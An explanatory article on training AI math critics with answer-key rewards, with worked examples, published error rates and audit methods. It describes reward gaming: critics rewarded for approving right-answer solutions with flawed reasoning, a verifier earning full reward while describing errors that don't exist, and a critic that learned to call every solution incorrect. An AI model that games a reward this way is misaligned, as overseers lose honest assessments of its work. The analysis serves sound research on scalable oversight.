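# Penalties for correctly flagging flawed reasoning in solutions with right final answers

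## How an answer key grades a critic

A math critic is a language model that reads a math problem and a worked solution, usually written by another language model called the solver, and judges whether and where the reasoning goes wrong. The critic writes out its analysis and ends with a verdict of "sound" or "flawed". Many developers train critics by comparing these verdicts with an answer key. A solution counts as sound if its final answer matches the key, and the critic earns a reward for agreeing. This method is cheap, but some solutions reach the right answer through a mistake, and the method then rewards a critic for overlooking the mistake and withholds the reward if the critic correctly points it out.

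### Why people train critics

People cannot read everything that solvers write, and on hard problems they cannot always judge what they do read. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) argues for training critics partly because errors become harder for people to spot as solutions grow longer and more intricate. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first error in solutions to school, competition and Olympiad problems. The experts hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed. Researchers hope critics can take over some of this reading as part of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can no longer reliably check unaided.

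The idea predates current models. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled many solutions to each grade-school problem and kept the one that a trained verifier ranked highest. When a critic writes out its objections, a developer can also send the critique back to the solver for revision or use the critic's verdicts to reward the solver during training.

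Critics matter most where there is no answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points to proofs, which often have no final number to check, and to open problems, which have no known solution. Where a key exists, a short program can already check the answer, and a critic can add a judgment of the reasoning.

### Outcome labels and step labels

To train a critic, a developer needs labeled solutions. An outcome label marks the whole solution "sound" if its final answer matches the answer key and "flawed" if it does not. A step label marks whether a single step is correct.

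Good step labels take a lot of human work. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution. After cleaning the data, they had labels for 1,560 solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They used human labellers because they saw no simple way to automate the job.

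A program can assign outcome labels without an annotator. It extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference answer. The test may use string rules, numeric tolerances or symbolic comparison, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such programs. Anyone with problems and reference answers can therefore label as many solutions as a solver can generate. Tang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of about 120,000 problems and, for each problem, kept at most one solution with a right answer and one with a wrong answer.

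Outcome labels are also less open to dispute than judgments about reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) put solutions to hard physics questions through two independent reviews, one by physicists and one by language models arguing with each other. For solutions that both covered, the reviews agreed on whether the final answer was right 95.6% of the time and on whether the reasoning contained an error 79.3% of the time. Where both named a faulty step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time.

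*VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable and hard to game as long as the checker is trustworthy, which helps explain the preference for answer keys. But a single label for a whole solution gives no information about which steps were good.

### The reward

Reinforcement learning trains a critic by scoring its critiques, so nobody has to supply an ideal critique for it to imitate. The critic writes several critiques of the same solution, a reward function scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the critic's parameters to make high-scoring critiques more likely and low-scoring ones less so. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that measures each critique's reward relative to its group, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The result, called the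 advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers that critique's likelihood.

The basic reward for a critic compares two values. Let *y* be the outcome label, 1 for sound and 0 for flawed, and let *v* be the critic's verdict in the same code. Then

reward = 1 if *v* = *y*, and 0 otherwise.

Tang and colleagues use exactly this rule for the judgment part of their reward. The text of the critique does not enter into it.

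Other developers use different reward values. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) subtract a point for disagreement, whereas Tang and colleagues give zero. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give 0.7 for agreement, and they reward only the final judgment because they find the intermediate steps of a critique hard to verify. One experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) similarly rewards a model when its assessment of another model's solution matches the true correctness of the final answer. In all of these variations, the verdict that agrees with the answer key still earns more.

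Trainers do guard against other shortcuts. Shi and Jin drop problems for which the solver produced only right answers or only wrong ones, because a critic could otherwise learn to guess from a problem's difficulty instead of looking for the mistake. Their critic's accuracy on competition problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training. But accuracy here means agreement with the answer key, so a critic could approve every solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning without lowering its accuracy.

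### A fraction that comes out right by accident

A bag holds 64 marbles, and 16 of them are red. What fraction of the marbles is red? A solver writes:

1. The fraction of red marbles is 16/64.
2. Cancel the 6s: 16/64 = 1/4.
3. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is right, because dividing 16 and 64 by 16 gives 1/4. But Step 2 gets there by striking out a digit that the two numbers share, which is not a valid operation on fractions. If the bag held 65 marbles, the same step would turn 16/65 into 1/5, which is wrong. Among fractions below 1 with two-digit numerators and denominators, it gives the right value in only four cases, apart from the trivial cancelling of zeros.

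The checker compares the final answer, 1/4, with the answer key, finds a match and labels the solution sound. A critic that flags the error in step 2 therefore scores 0, while one that passes the solution scores 1, whether it misread step 2 or skipped it.

Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of this solution and two of them catch the false cancellation. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Under the formula that Chen and colleagues use, each of the six mistaken critiques has an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the two correct ones has an advantage of about −1.73, so training makes the correct critiques rarer.

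The answer key accurately labels whether the final answer is correct, and for some critics that is a fair test. The prompt in *Heimdall* asks whether the final answer is correct, so a critic that replies "yes" to the marble solution is right. The prompt in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks for a judgment on every paragraph and a separate one on the final answer, so a critic could mark step 2 as wrong and still match the key, though an outcome-only reward gives it no direct incentive to do so. The penalty arises when the developer wants a single verdict to cover the reasoning as well. *Checking the Checkers* likewise counts a right answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive if the designer intends the reward to reflect valid reasoning.

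### Four kinds of solution

A solution's reasoning can be sound or flawed, and its answer right or wrong, which makes four combinations. The counts in the table come from Yeadon and colleagues, who labelled 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions. The same four combinations apply to mathematics.

| | Right answer (outcome label: sound) | Wrong answer (outcome label: flawed) |
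|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Label correct: 130 solutions | Label wrong, but the cell is nearly empty: 0 solutions |
| **Flawed reasoning** | **Label misleading, as with 16/64: 24 solutions** | Label correct: 83 solutions |

A solution in the misleading cell is a flawed positive. Many papers use the term "false positive" instead, but Shao and colleagues apply that term to verifiers that accept bad proofs.

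Flawed positives also occur outside toy arithmetic. Part of one physics question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down", but its justification was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity. The frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass, so the answer matched the key.

Yang, Wang and colleagues assume that solvers rarely make intermediate errors and still reach the right answer. Whether that holds depends heavily on the problems. In *ProcessBench*, whose solutions come from Qwen and Llama models, the share of right-answer solutions with an error ranged from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest set. Uesato and colleagues had already measured these errors separately in 2022, because an answer key can filter out bad reasoning only when it leads to a wrong answer.

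The opposite cell, sound reasoning with a wrong answer, is nearly empty because a solver who reads the problem correctly and makes only valid steps reaches a correct conclusion. A wrong answer means the solver made an error somewhere, even if only in copying the last number. Zheng and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of cases combined a wrong final answer with reasoning that their annotators judged correct, and they discarded those cases.

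The exceptions mostly come from the grading. If a solver writes 0.25 and a crude checker accepts only the string "1/4", a sound solution gets labeled "flawed". *TinyV* (2025), a study of right answers that rule-based checkers reject, found that the most common causes were differences in language, formatting and notation. The key can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged the reference answer incorrect or physically defective in 16 of them. They also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. The zero in the table therefore applies to a dataset with repaired keys, and a developer who uses a benchmark without correcting it should expect a few solutions in that cell.

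If the answer key is correct, a wrong final answer proves that the solution contains an error, but a right final answer is only evidence that it contains none.

### Naming the faulty step

Some developers ask the critic to locate the first error as well as give a verdict. In the *ProcessBench* format, the critic must give the first-error index, the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. (*ProcessBench* counts steps from 0, but the marble solution above counts from 1, so its first-error index is 2.) In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a 7-billion-parameter critic to produce this index, with a reward of 1.0 for a correct final judgment and 0.0 otherwise.

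This requires the critic to find the error instead of guessing between two verdicts, but it doesn't help with flawed positives if the index comes from the answer key. A developer might collect careful step labels for the wrong-answer solutions and give every right-answer solution −1. The marble solution then has the target −1, so a critic that correctly answers 2 earns 0, while one that answers −1 earns 1.

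*DeepCritic* addresses this problem with a stricter rule for assigning −1 in its automatically labelled data. A solution with the right answer got −1 only if, from each intermediate step, more than half of a solver's fresh attempts to finish the problem reached the right answer. This test still depends on final answers.

The same shortcut exists for process reward models, which score each step of a solution, usually with a number and no written critique. *FreePRM* (2025) labels every step correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong. All three lines of the marble solution then count as correct, including the cancellation. If the solver had set up 16/64 properly but wrongly simplified it to 1/5, the correct first line would count as incorrect. To allow for such labeling errors, the method gives the model a third option, a "buffer" to which it can assign probability when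 a step is doubtful.

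## Measuring how often a right answer rests on flawed reasoning

Outcome labels mislead a critic only as often as solvers reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Researchers usually measure this with the flawed-positive rate, the share of right-answer solutions that contain a reasoning error. Published rates vary in large part because the problems differ in difficulty, but also because researchers define errors differently and some rely on language models to check the solutions.

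### What counts as an error

Suppose a solver divides both sides of an equation by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero. The equation's only root is *x* = 2, so the division loses no roots and the answer is right. Researchers would not all classify this solution the same way.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give this example and count it as flawed. They sorted the faults in right-answer solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 solver into six types. Skipped checks of this kind were the most common, with 34 of 131 cases. (Another type, "numerical coincidence", includes the false cancellation in 16/64.)

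Zheng and colleagues would probably count it too. Their annotators looked for mathematical errors such as a wrong calculation, logical errors such as an unwarranted assumption, and conceptual errors such as a misread problem. They also looked for completeness errors, where a solution lacks a condition or justification it needs. The list was only a guide, and annotators could rely on their own expertise.

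Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) are more lenient in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. Their annotators looked for jumps in reasoning as well as logical, calculation and conceptual errors, but could disregard minor errors that did not affect the final answer. The unchecked division might well pass under this standard. It should also pass under the rule of Yeadon and colleagues, who mark a step wrong only if it makes a false claim, not merely because its justification is incomplete.

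Failed attempts raise a separate problem, because solvers often write them out before they find a method that works. Yeadon and colleagues do not count it as a flaw when a solver tries an approach, finds it inadequate and drops it, but they do count a false statement made along the way. In their pilot study, annotators disagreed more about how to treat failed attempts than about any other question.

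A developer should measure the rate under the rule the critic is supposed to apply. If the critic should object to the unchecked division, a rate measured under Wang and colleagues' more lenient rule understates how often the outcome label will contradict the critic.

### The *ProcessBench* rates

The most detailed human count comes from *ProcessBench*, which contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems from four public test sets. Half of the solutions have right final answers. The models broke their text into paragraphs inconsistently, so the researchers had a language model divide each solution again into steps of comparable size. They removed any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

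Three experts then marked the first error in each solution. If they did not all agree on its location, a fourth expert and, if necessary, a fifth also annotated the solution, until three agreed. The researchers discarded a solution if no three of the five experts agreed. They discarded 30% of the solutions overall, most of them for this reason.

| Problem set | Right-answer solutions | Of these, flawed | Flawed-positive rate | First three experts agreed (flawed solutions) | First three experts agreed (sound solutions) |
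|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The agreement figures for flawed solutions include solutions with wrong answers. The share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning rises steeply with problem difficulty, and Zheng and colleagues saw the same rise for every solver. No solver was notably worse than the others.

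Each rate covers only solutions with right answers, so the even split between right and wrong answers does not distort it. But the researchers also balanced their selection so that neither the weakest nor the strongest solvers would dominate. Weak solvers seldom get an Olympiad problem right, so they supply a larger share of the right answers here than they would in a random sample. This probably has little effect on the overall rates, because the individual solvers had broadly similar rates.

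The discarded solutions are a bigger worry, because experts had to agree on the exact step where a solution first went wrong. All five could call a solution flawed, and it would still be dropped if they disagreed about the step. Experts who judged a solution sound had no step to disagree about. On Omni-MATH, 26.6% of the flawed solutions that were kept had needed all five experts, compared with 6.2% of the sound ones. The discarded solutions were probably flawed more often than the kept ones, which would make the 51.8% figure too low.

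If the 30% discard rate applied evenly, the researchers started with about 714 right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems and dropped 214. The true rate of flawed reasoning would then be between 36%, if every dropped solution was sound, and 66%, if every one was flawed. The rate is more likely to be in the upper part of that range, although some of the dropped solutions may have been impossible to classify.

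The solvers also date from 2024, and problems they could barely solve may be routine for a current model. The rise with difficulty is more likely to hold for current models than the exact percentages are.

### Other counts, by people and by models

In 2022, a hand check of the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model's answers to 100 MATH problems found the same rise, with a rate of 8% overall and 30% at the hardest of five levels. The overall rate is less than half the *ProcessBench* figure for the same problem set. One likely reason is that Minerva solved only about 28% of MATH, so most of its right answers were to the easier problems.

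Wang and colleagues also had human annotators check solutions, using three sets of 90 to 100 problems each. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning again rose with difficulty for Qwen2.5-Math-72B. Specialisation mattered more than size. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the mathematical model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower rate than the much larger general model Llama 3.1 70B, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. In these comparisons, a reward model picked the best of 256 samples, so the rates describe selected solutions. The researchers did not test models that produce long chains of reasoning.

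Human checking is slow, so other researchers have used judge models, which are language models prompted to check the steps. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had Qwen3-32B look for flawed reasoning in right-answer solutions to problems from DAPO-Math, a training set for reinforcement learning. The judge flagged between 20% and 40% of the right answers from three solvers: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-1.7B. When the researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward, it got steadily more answers right, but the share of those answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30% throughout the run.

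Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, got a similar figure with Claude as the judge. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the right answers among 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One of their examples asks for the minimum number of weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among four coins, which should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solver weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins and draws conclusions from which side is heavier. But genuine coins would weigh 3 grams on one side and 8 on the other, so the scale would tilt anyway, and the tilt doesn't help identify the counterfeit. The final answer of two weighings is still correct.

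Judge models are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. Ding and colleagues found that many models object to trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found the opposite problem by having judges read 720 solutions, first as written and then with planted errors. Errors in the reasoning that left the final answer correct barely lowered the judges' acceptance rates. Changing only the final number lowered acceptance to 18% for V4-Flash and 34% for Qwen3.6. Such a judge will miss many flawed positives, because their final answers are correct.

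Mang and colleagues tested stronger solvers on 32 questions chosen to provoke flawed reasoning. Their small solver had answered each question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but every right answer it gave rested on flawed reasoning. Among the stronger solvers, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because of how the questions were chosen, these are not estimates of the rates on ordinary problems. The samples are also small, and the 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from about 5% to 31%. Still, the results show that much stronger solvers sometimes reached right answers through flawed reasoning in 2025.

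To look for a cause, the same researchers made the small solver answer without any working and examined its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems on which the solver had made a "miracle step", an abrupt jump to a correct result without a valid derivation. The researchers suspect that the solver had memorised many of these answers during pretraining, but acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. If they are right, flawed positives should be more common on well-known public problems than on new ones.

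### Current models

Two studies from August and September 2026 cover more recent solvers, though neither measures the rate of reasoning errors in mathematics specifically.

Yeadon and colleagues collected physics solutions from three recent models. Of the 154 with right answers, 24 (15.6%) were flawed positives. The margin of error for a sample of this size is usually about 6 points either way, but the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the three models answered the same questions. The researchers probably lowered the rate by leaving out multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder, removing questions that tested only recall, and not counting missing justifications as errors. The labels were also difficult to settle, and the lead author had to decide 16 of the 24 cases.

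*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models took shortcuts on competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A model takes a shortcut when it guesses, searches or recalls a formula instead of doing the derivation that the problem is meant to test. A panel of judge models found shortcuts in 8.2% of right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% from GPT-5.5, 23.7% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% from the older GPT-4.1.

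A shortcut isn't always an error. In one problem, the solver had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, then tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Every number has only one prime factorisation, so no other answer was possible. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the solver skipped the intended number theory, but a critic would be right to call the solution sound. A critic should object to another solution, in which the solver identified a thallium salt by recalling thallium sulfate and confirming that the metal made up the required 81% of the mass, without ruling out other compounds.

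The researchers ran an automated step checker on solutions with right answers to see how much shortcuts and errors overlap. It passed 14.7% of the 109 solutions with shortcuts and flagged local errors in 53.0% of the 117 without shortcuts. The second figure is only weak evidence that the flawed-positive rate on these hard problems is as high as on Omni-MATH, because automated checkers often flag too much.

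The measurements also test the assumption by Yang and colleagues, who gave no figures, that flawed positives are rare. Part of their argument was that a critic guessing between two verdicts will be right half the time, while a solver is much less likely to guess a number correctly. That comparison holds, but flawed positives are rare on GSM8K and on few other benchmarks. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had already written in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that solvers "regularly" reach right answers through flawed steps.

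The closest evidence comes from DAPO-Math, the problem set Yang and colleagues used for training. The judge of Ding and colleagues flagged the reasoning behind 20% to 40% of right answers on it. Some of those flags were surely false alarms, but even if the judge wrongly flagged a tenth of the sound solutions and missed no flawed ones, the true rates would still be 11% to 33%.

### Which right answers reach the critic

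A critic's training set is rarely a random sample of a solver's output. Yang and colleagues sample several solutions to each problem, drop the problems where all are right or all are wrong, and keep one right and one wrong solution for each of the rest. Tang and colleagues also keep at most one of each per problem. This selection balances the verdicts but also tends to raise the flawed-positive rate.

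This is because flawed positives cluster on problems that the solver usually fails. Ding and colleagues grouped problems by how often a solver answered them correctly and found that the flawed share of right answers was highest where the solver seldom succeeded. In the Minerva check, too, when only one of 256 attempts at a problem had the right answer, that answer rested on flawed reasoning about 30% of the time, compared with 8% overall.

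Suppose a solver makes eight attempts at each problem. On the easier half of the problems, it gets seven attempts right per problem, and 5% of those right answers are flawed. On the harder half, it gets one attempt right per problem, and 50% of those right answers are flawed. Across all its right answers, the flawed-positive rate is 10.6%. If the developer keeps one right answer per problem, the rate rises to 27.5%, because the harder problems now supply half of the right answers instead of an eighth.

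### How many flawed solutions carry the wrong label

The flawed-positive rate is the share of solutions with right answers that have flawed reasoning. A developer training a critic to find errors also needs to know what share of all flawed solutions are labeled sound because their final answers are right. That share depends on both the flawed-positive rate and the solver's accuracy.

Let *a* be the fraction of solutions with the right answer, and let *f* be the flawed-positive rate. The right-answer solutions that contain an error then make up *af* of the total. The wrong-answer solutions make up 1 − *a* and, if the answer key is correct, nearly all of them are flawed. So

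share of flawed solutions labelled sound = *af* / (*af* + 1 − *a*).

With *a* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.518, as in the Omni-MATH part of *ProcessBench*, the numerator is 0.259 and the denominator is 0.759. Grading by final answer alone therefore marks 34% of the flawed solutions as sound. If accuracy *a* rises to 0.8 and *f* stays the same, that share rises to 67%.

| Flawed-positive rate (*f*) | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 80% | Accuracy 95% |
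|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 17% | 49% |
| 20% | 17% | 44% | 79% |
| 51.8% | 34% | 67% | 91% |

A more accurate solver can therefore make the labels worse for the critic. It produces fewer wrong answers, which are the flawed solutions that the answer key labels correctly. Unless *f* also falls, flawed positives make up a larger share of the flawed solutions that remain.

In the formula, the ratio of mislabelled to correctly labelled flawed solutions is *f* × *a*/(1 − *a*). When accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, *a*/(1 − *a*) rises from 1 to 4, so *f* must drop to a quarter of its old value, from 51.8% to about 13%, to keep the share at 34%. At 95% accuracy, *f* would have to be below 3%.

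In Yeadon and colleagues' data on current models, 65% of the final answers were right, and 15.6% of those rested on flawed reasoning (the flawed-positive rate). Of the 107 flawed solutions, 24 had the right answer, so labeling solutions by their final answers would have marked 22% of the flawed ones as sound.

It is unclear whether *f* falls fast enough as solvers improve. In the training run by Ding and colleagues, accuracy rose and *f* hardly changed, which is the unfavourable case. Ren and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models on 289 problems and found that shortcuts became less common, but slowly and not always. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, the share of all solutions with a shortcut fell from 49.5% to 37.0%. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. If flawed positives decline as GPT's shortcuts did,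 a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% would be enough to cancel the improvement.

Developers also tend to give better solvers harder problems. Accuracy then drops again, which lowers the share, but *f* rises with difficulty.

If a developer keeps equal numbers of right and wrong answers, *a* is 0.5 in the training set whatever the solver's accuracy. The share of flawed solutions that have the right answer is then *f*/(1 + *f*), which cannot exceed one half, even though picking one right answer per problem raises *f*. Balancing the training set doesn't change the solutions that the critic reads in use. If those come from a strong solver and the developer doesn't balance them, most of the flawed ones may have the right answer.

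### Auditing a training set

How often a right answer rests on flawed reasoning depends heavily on the problems, the solver and the filtering, so a developer cannot safely rely on a rate from a published study. Measuring it requires checking a few hundred solutions by hand.

The developer first writes down what counts as an error, including how to treat missing justifications, harmless slips and abandoned attempts. The developer then draws right-answer solutions at random from the training set, after all filtering, taking at most one per problem. Solutions to the same problem tend to share errors, so they provide less information than an equal number of solutions to different problems. At least two people who can follow the mathematics should then check each solution separately and settle their disagreements afterwards.

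Measuring a rate only requires annotators to decide whether each solution contains an error. The two reviews of the physics solutions showed that this is much easier than finding the first error. Leaving out the location also avoids discarding solutions that everyone considers flawed.

Suppose the annotators find errors in 40 of 200 solutions. The estimated rate is 20%, and the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.055,

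or 5.5 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 14.5% and 25.5%. Halving the margin would take 800 solutions. If the training set mixes easy and hard problems, it makes sense to audit each level separately, because an average of 20% could combine 4% on one with 50% on another.

A judge model can extend the audit to a larger set if the developer first measures the judge's errors. Suppose the judge reads the same 200 solutions without seeing the human labels. It flags 24 of the 40 flawed solutions (60%) and 16 of the 160 sound ones (a 10% false-alarm rate). The developer then runs the judge on 10,000 solutions with right final answers to new problems, and it flags 26% of them.

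That 26% combines real flaws and false alarms. If *c* is the share of flawed solutions that the judge catches and *q* is its false-alarm rate, then

share flagged = *cf* + *q*(1 − *f*), and so *f* = (share flagged − *q*) / (*c* − *q*).

Here *f* = (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.32. The judge's count was too low because the flawed solutions it missed outnumbered the sound ones it wrongly flagged. A judge that caught 90% of flaws and wrongly flagged 20% of sound solutions would also report 26% if the true rate were only 9%. The 26.28% that Ye and colleagues obtained from Claude is therefore hard to interpret without Claude's error rates on the same kind of solutions.

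The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the accuracy of the judge's measured error rates. A catch rate of 60% measured on 40 flawed solutions has a margin of error of about 15 points. The corrected rate is 46% if the judge really catches 45% of flawed solutions, and 25% if it catches 75%. The judge may also do worse on the new batch than on the old one. Ren and colleagues found that their judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems that were too hard for the judges themselves.

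Checking the judge directly on the new batch is safer. The developer takes 100 solutions that the judge flagged and 100 that it passed, and has people read both groups. If 74 of the flagged solutions and 17 of the passed ones are flawed, weighting each group by its share of the whole batch gives a rate of 0.26 × 0.74 + 0.74 × 0.17, or 32% again. The weighting corrects for the overrepresentation of flagged solutions in the sample.

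The earlier formula can go badly wrong with a sample like that. Ren and colleagues had experts label 300 solutions, deliberately including many that an early version of their judge had flagged. In that sample, the final panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Putting those error rates into the formula with the 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a true rate of −20%, which is impossible. The 17% false-alarm rate is too high for ordinary solutions because the sample contained so many that looked suspicious. For their own correction, Ren and colleagues used the weighted method with the early judge's verdicts on all solutions, right or wrong, from three strong solvers. This raised the estimated share of shortcuts from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from about 13% to about 22% in physics.

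## Working out what the wrong labels reward

An audit counts the flawed solutions labeled "sound". Their effect on a critic depends on which verdict gets the higher reward on those solutions, and a developer can work this out from the reward rule before training.

### The verdict that earns most

Under the basic rule, a verdict earns 1 if it agrees with the outcome label and 0 if it does not. Suppose the critic has read a solution and puts the probability that the final answer matches the key at *p*. Then

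expected reward for "sound" = *p*

expected reward for "flawed" = 1 − *p*

"Sound" earns more whenever *p* is above one half. An error in the reasoning affects this comparison only by lowering *p*. In the marble problem, the critic can easily confirm that the answer is 1/4, so *p* is close to 1 and "sound" earns more even if the critic has spotted the false cancellation.

The other reward values described earlier give the same threshold. If disagreement earns −1, as in *Heimdall*, the two verdicts earn 2*p* − 1 and 1 − 2*p*, which are equal when *p* is one half. A reward of 0.7 for agreement multiplies both sides of the comparison by 0.7. The threshold moves only if the developer sets different rewards for the two verdicts.

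Often the critic cannot work out the answer and knows only that the solution contains an error. In that case, *p* is the share of flawed solutions that have the right answer. On the Omni-MATH part of *ProcessBench* that share is 34%, so the critic earns more by saying "flawed" (0.66 on average) than "sound" (0.34). With the same flawed-positive rate and a solver that is right 80% of the time, the share would be 67%, and the critic would earn more by saying "sound" even if it was certain of the error.

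Balancing right and wrong answers in the training set rules out that last case, because the share then cannot exceed one half. Balancing makes no difference to a critic that can solve the problem, because solving it already shows whether the solution's answer is right.

A critic with no information about a solution does best by always giving the more common verdict. *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a solver and a critic together, reports this problem early in training, when most of the solver's answers were wrong. The critic quickly learned to call every solution incorrect, so the researchers had to give the rarer label more weight.

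So the reward trains the critic to predict whether the final answer is right. Checking the steps is one way to do that, and it may be the best way when the critic cannot solve the problem itself. But if it can, it can earn full reward by comparing its own answer with the solution's, without reading the steps.

The reward also doesn't depend on the content of a complaint. Shao and colleagues point out that a verifier rewarded only for its score on a flawed proof can earn the full reward while describing errors that don't exist. Similarly, a critic that reads a solution with a wrong answer earns 1 for the verdict "flawed", whatever its objection.

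### Uses for which the outcome label is right

None of this is a fault if the developer wants right answers. A critic that picks one solution out of many should pick the marble solution over one that ends in 1/5, so labelling the marble solution acceptable is correct for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues observe that a test in which a model chooses the best of several solutions checks only the answers, so a model that marks down flawed positives can score worse on it.

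Weighted voting is another such use. Chen and colleagues have a model judge its own solutions and use those judgments when counting votes for each final answer. A critic can also replace the answer key in training a solver, where it only has to predict whether the final answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, asked a model of about 26 billion parameters whether each final answer was correct and used the probability it gave for yes, in effect *p*, as the solver's reward. The solver, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 72.2% to 76.8% on a 500-problem test set. Training with the real answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards raised the score by only 0.65 points.

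The labels are wrong when someone will rely on the critic's assessment of the reasoning, as with proofs and open problems, feedback that tells a solver or student which step to repair, and rewards meant to discourage bad methods. In these cases, the developer usually trains the critic on problems with an answer key and then uses it on problems without one. A critic that learned to judge solutions by working out the answer then loses its main source of evidence.

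Agnihotri and Kapoor separate the two jobs by asking first whether the final answer is correct, then which step contains the first error, with "none" as an option. For the marble solution, the replies "correct" and "step 2" are both true.

A label can be correct about a solution's answer and still be poor training for recognising right answers. Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on the same solutions with different labels and had each model choose the best of 500 solutions. Whole-solution labels from a strong process reward model led to noticeably better choices than labels from checking final answers. They name false positives as the main weakness of answer checking, but warn that the MATH problems arguably exaggerate it. A plausible explanation is that a flawed method can give the right answer on one problem and the wrong answer on another. A model that has learned to accept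 cancelling the 6s in 16/64 may also accept it in 16/65, where the answer is wrong.

### Step-checking as a by-product

A stronger defence is that critics learn to check steps even though the reward concerns answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* makes this case with a method called TIPS. The critic reasons in writing, labels every step and then judges the final answer, but only that last judgment earns a reward. Training will favour careful checking if it leads to better judgments about answers.

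The paper supports the argument with a lower bound on how much the critic's written reasoning reveals about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(*D* | *R*) − H(*P*) − H(*D* | *Y*, *R*)

Here *D* is the outcome label, *Y* is the full set of true step labels, and *R* is what the model has encoded about the solution before it starts to reason. H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the critic's error rate *P* on outcomes. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain for someone who knew every step label.

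Flawed positives increase the third term. If every error led to a wrong answer, the step labels would determine the outcome and the term would be zero. We can estimate the term roughly from *ProcessBench* by ignoring *R* and reducing the step labels to whether a solution contains any error. Half the answers are right, so the outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing whether a solution contains an error leaves about 0.11 bits of that uncertainty on the grade-school problems and 0.70 bits on Omni-MATH. Even for a critic that never misjudges an answer, the guaranteed information is therefore 0.89 bits on the grade-school problems but only 0.30 bits on Omni-MATH. A critic may learn more than the bound guarantees, but the argument is weakest where flawed positives are common.

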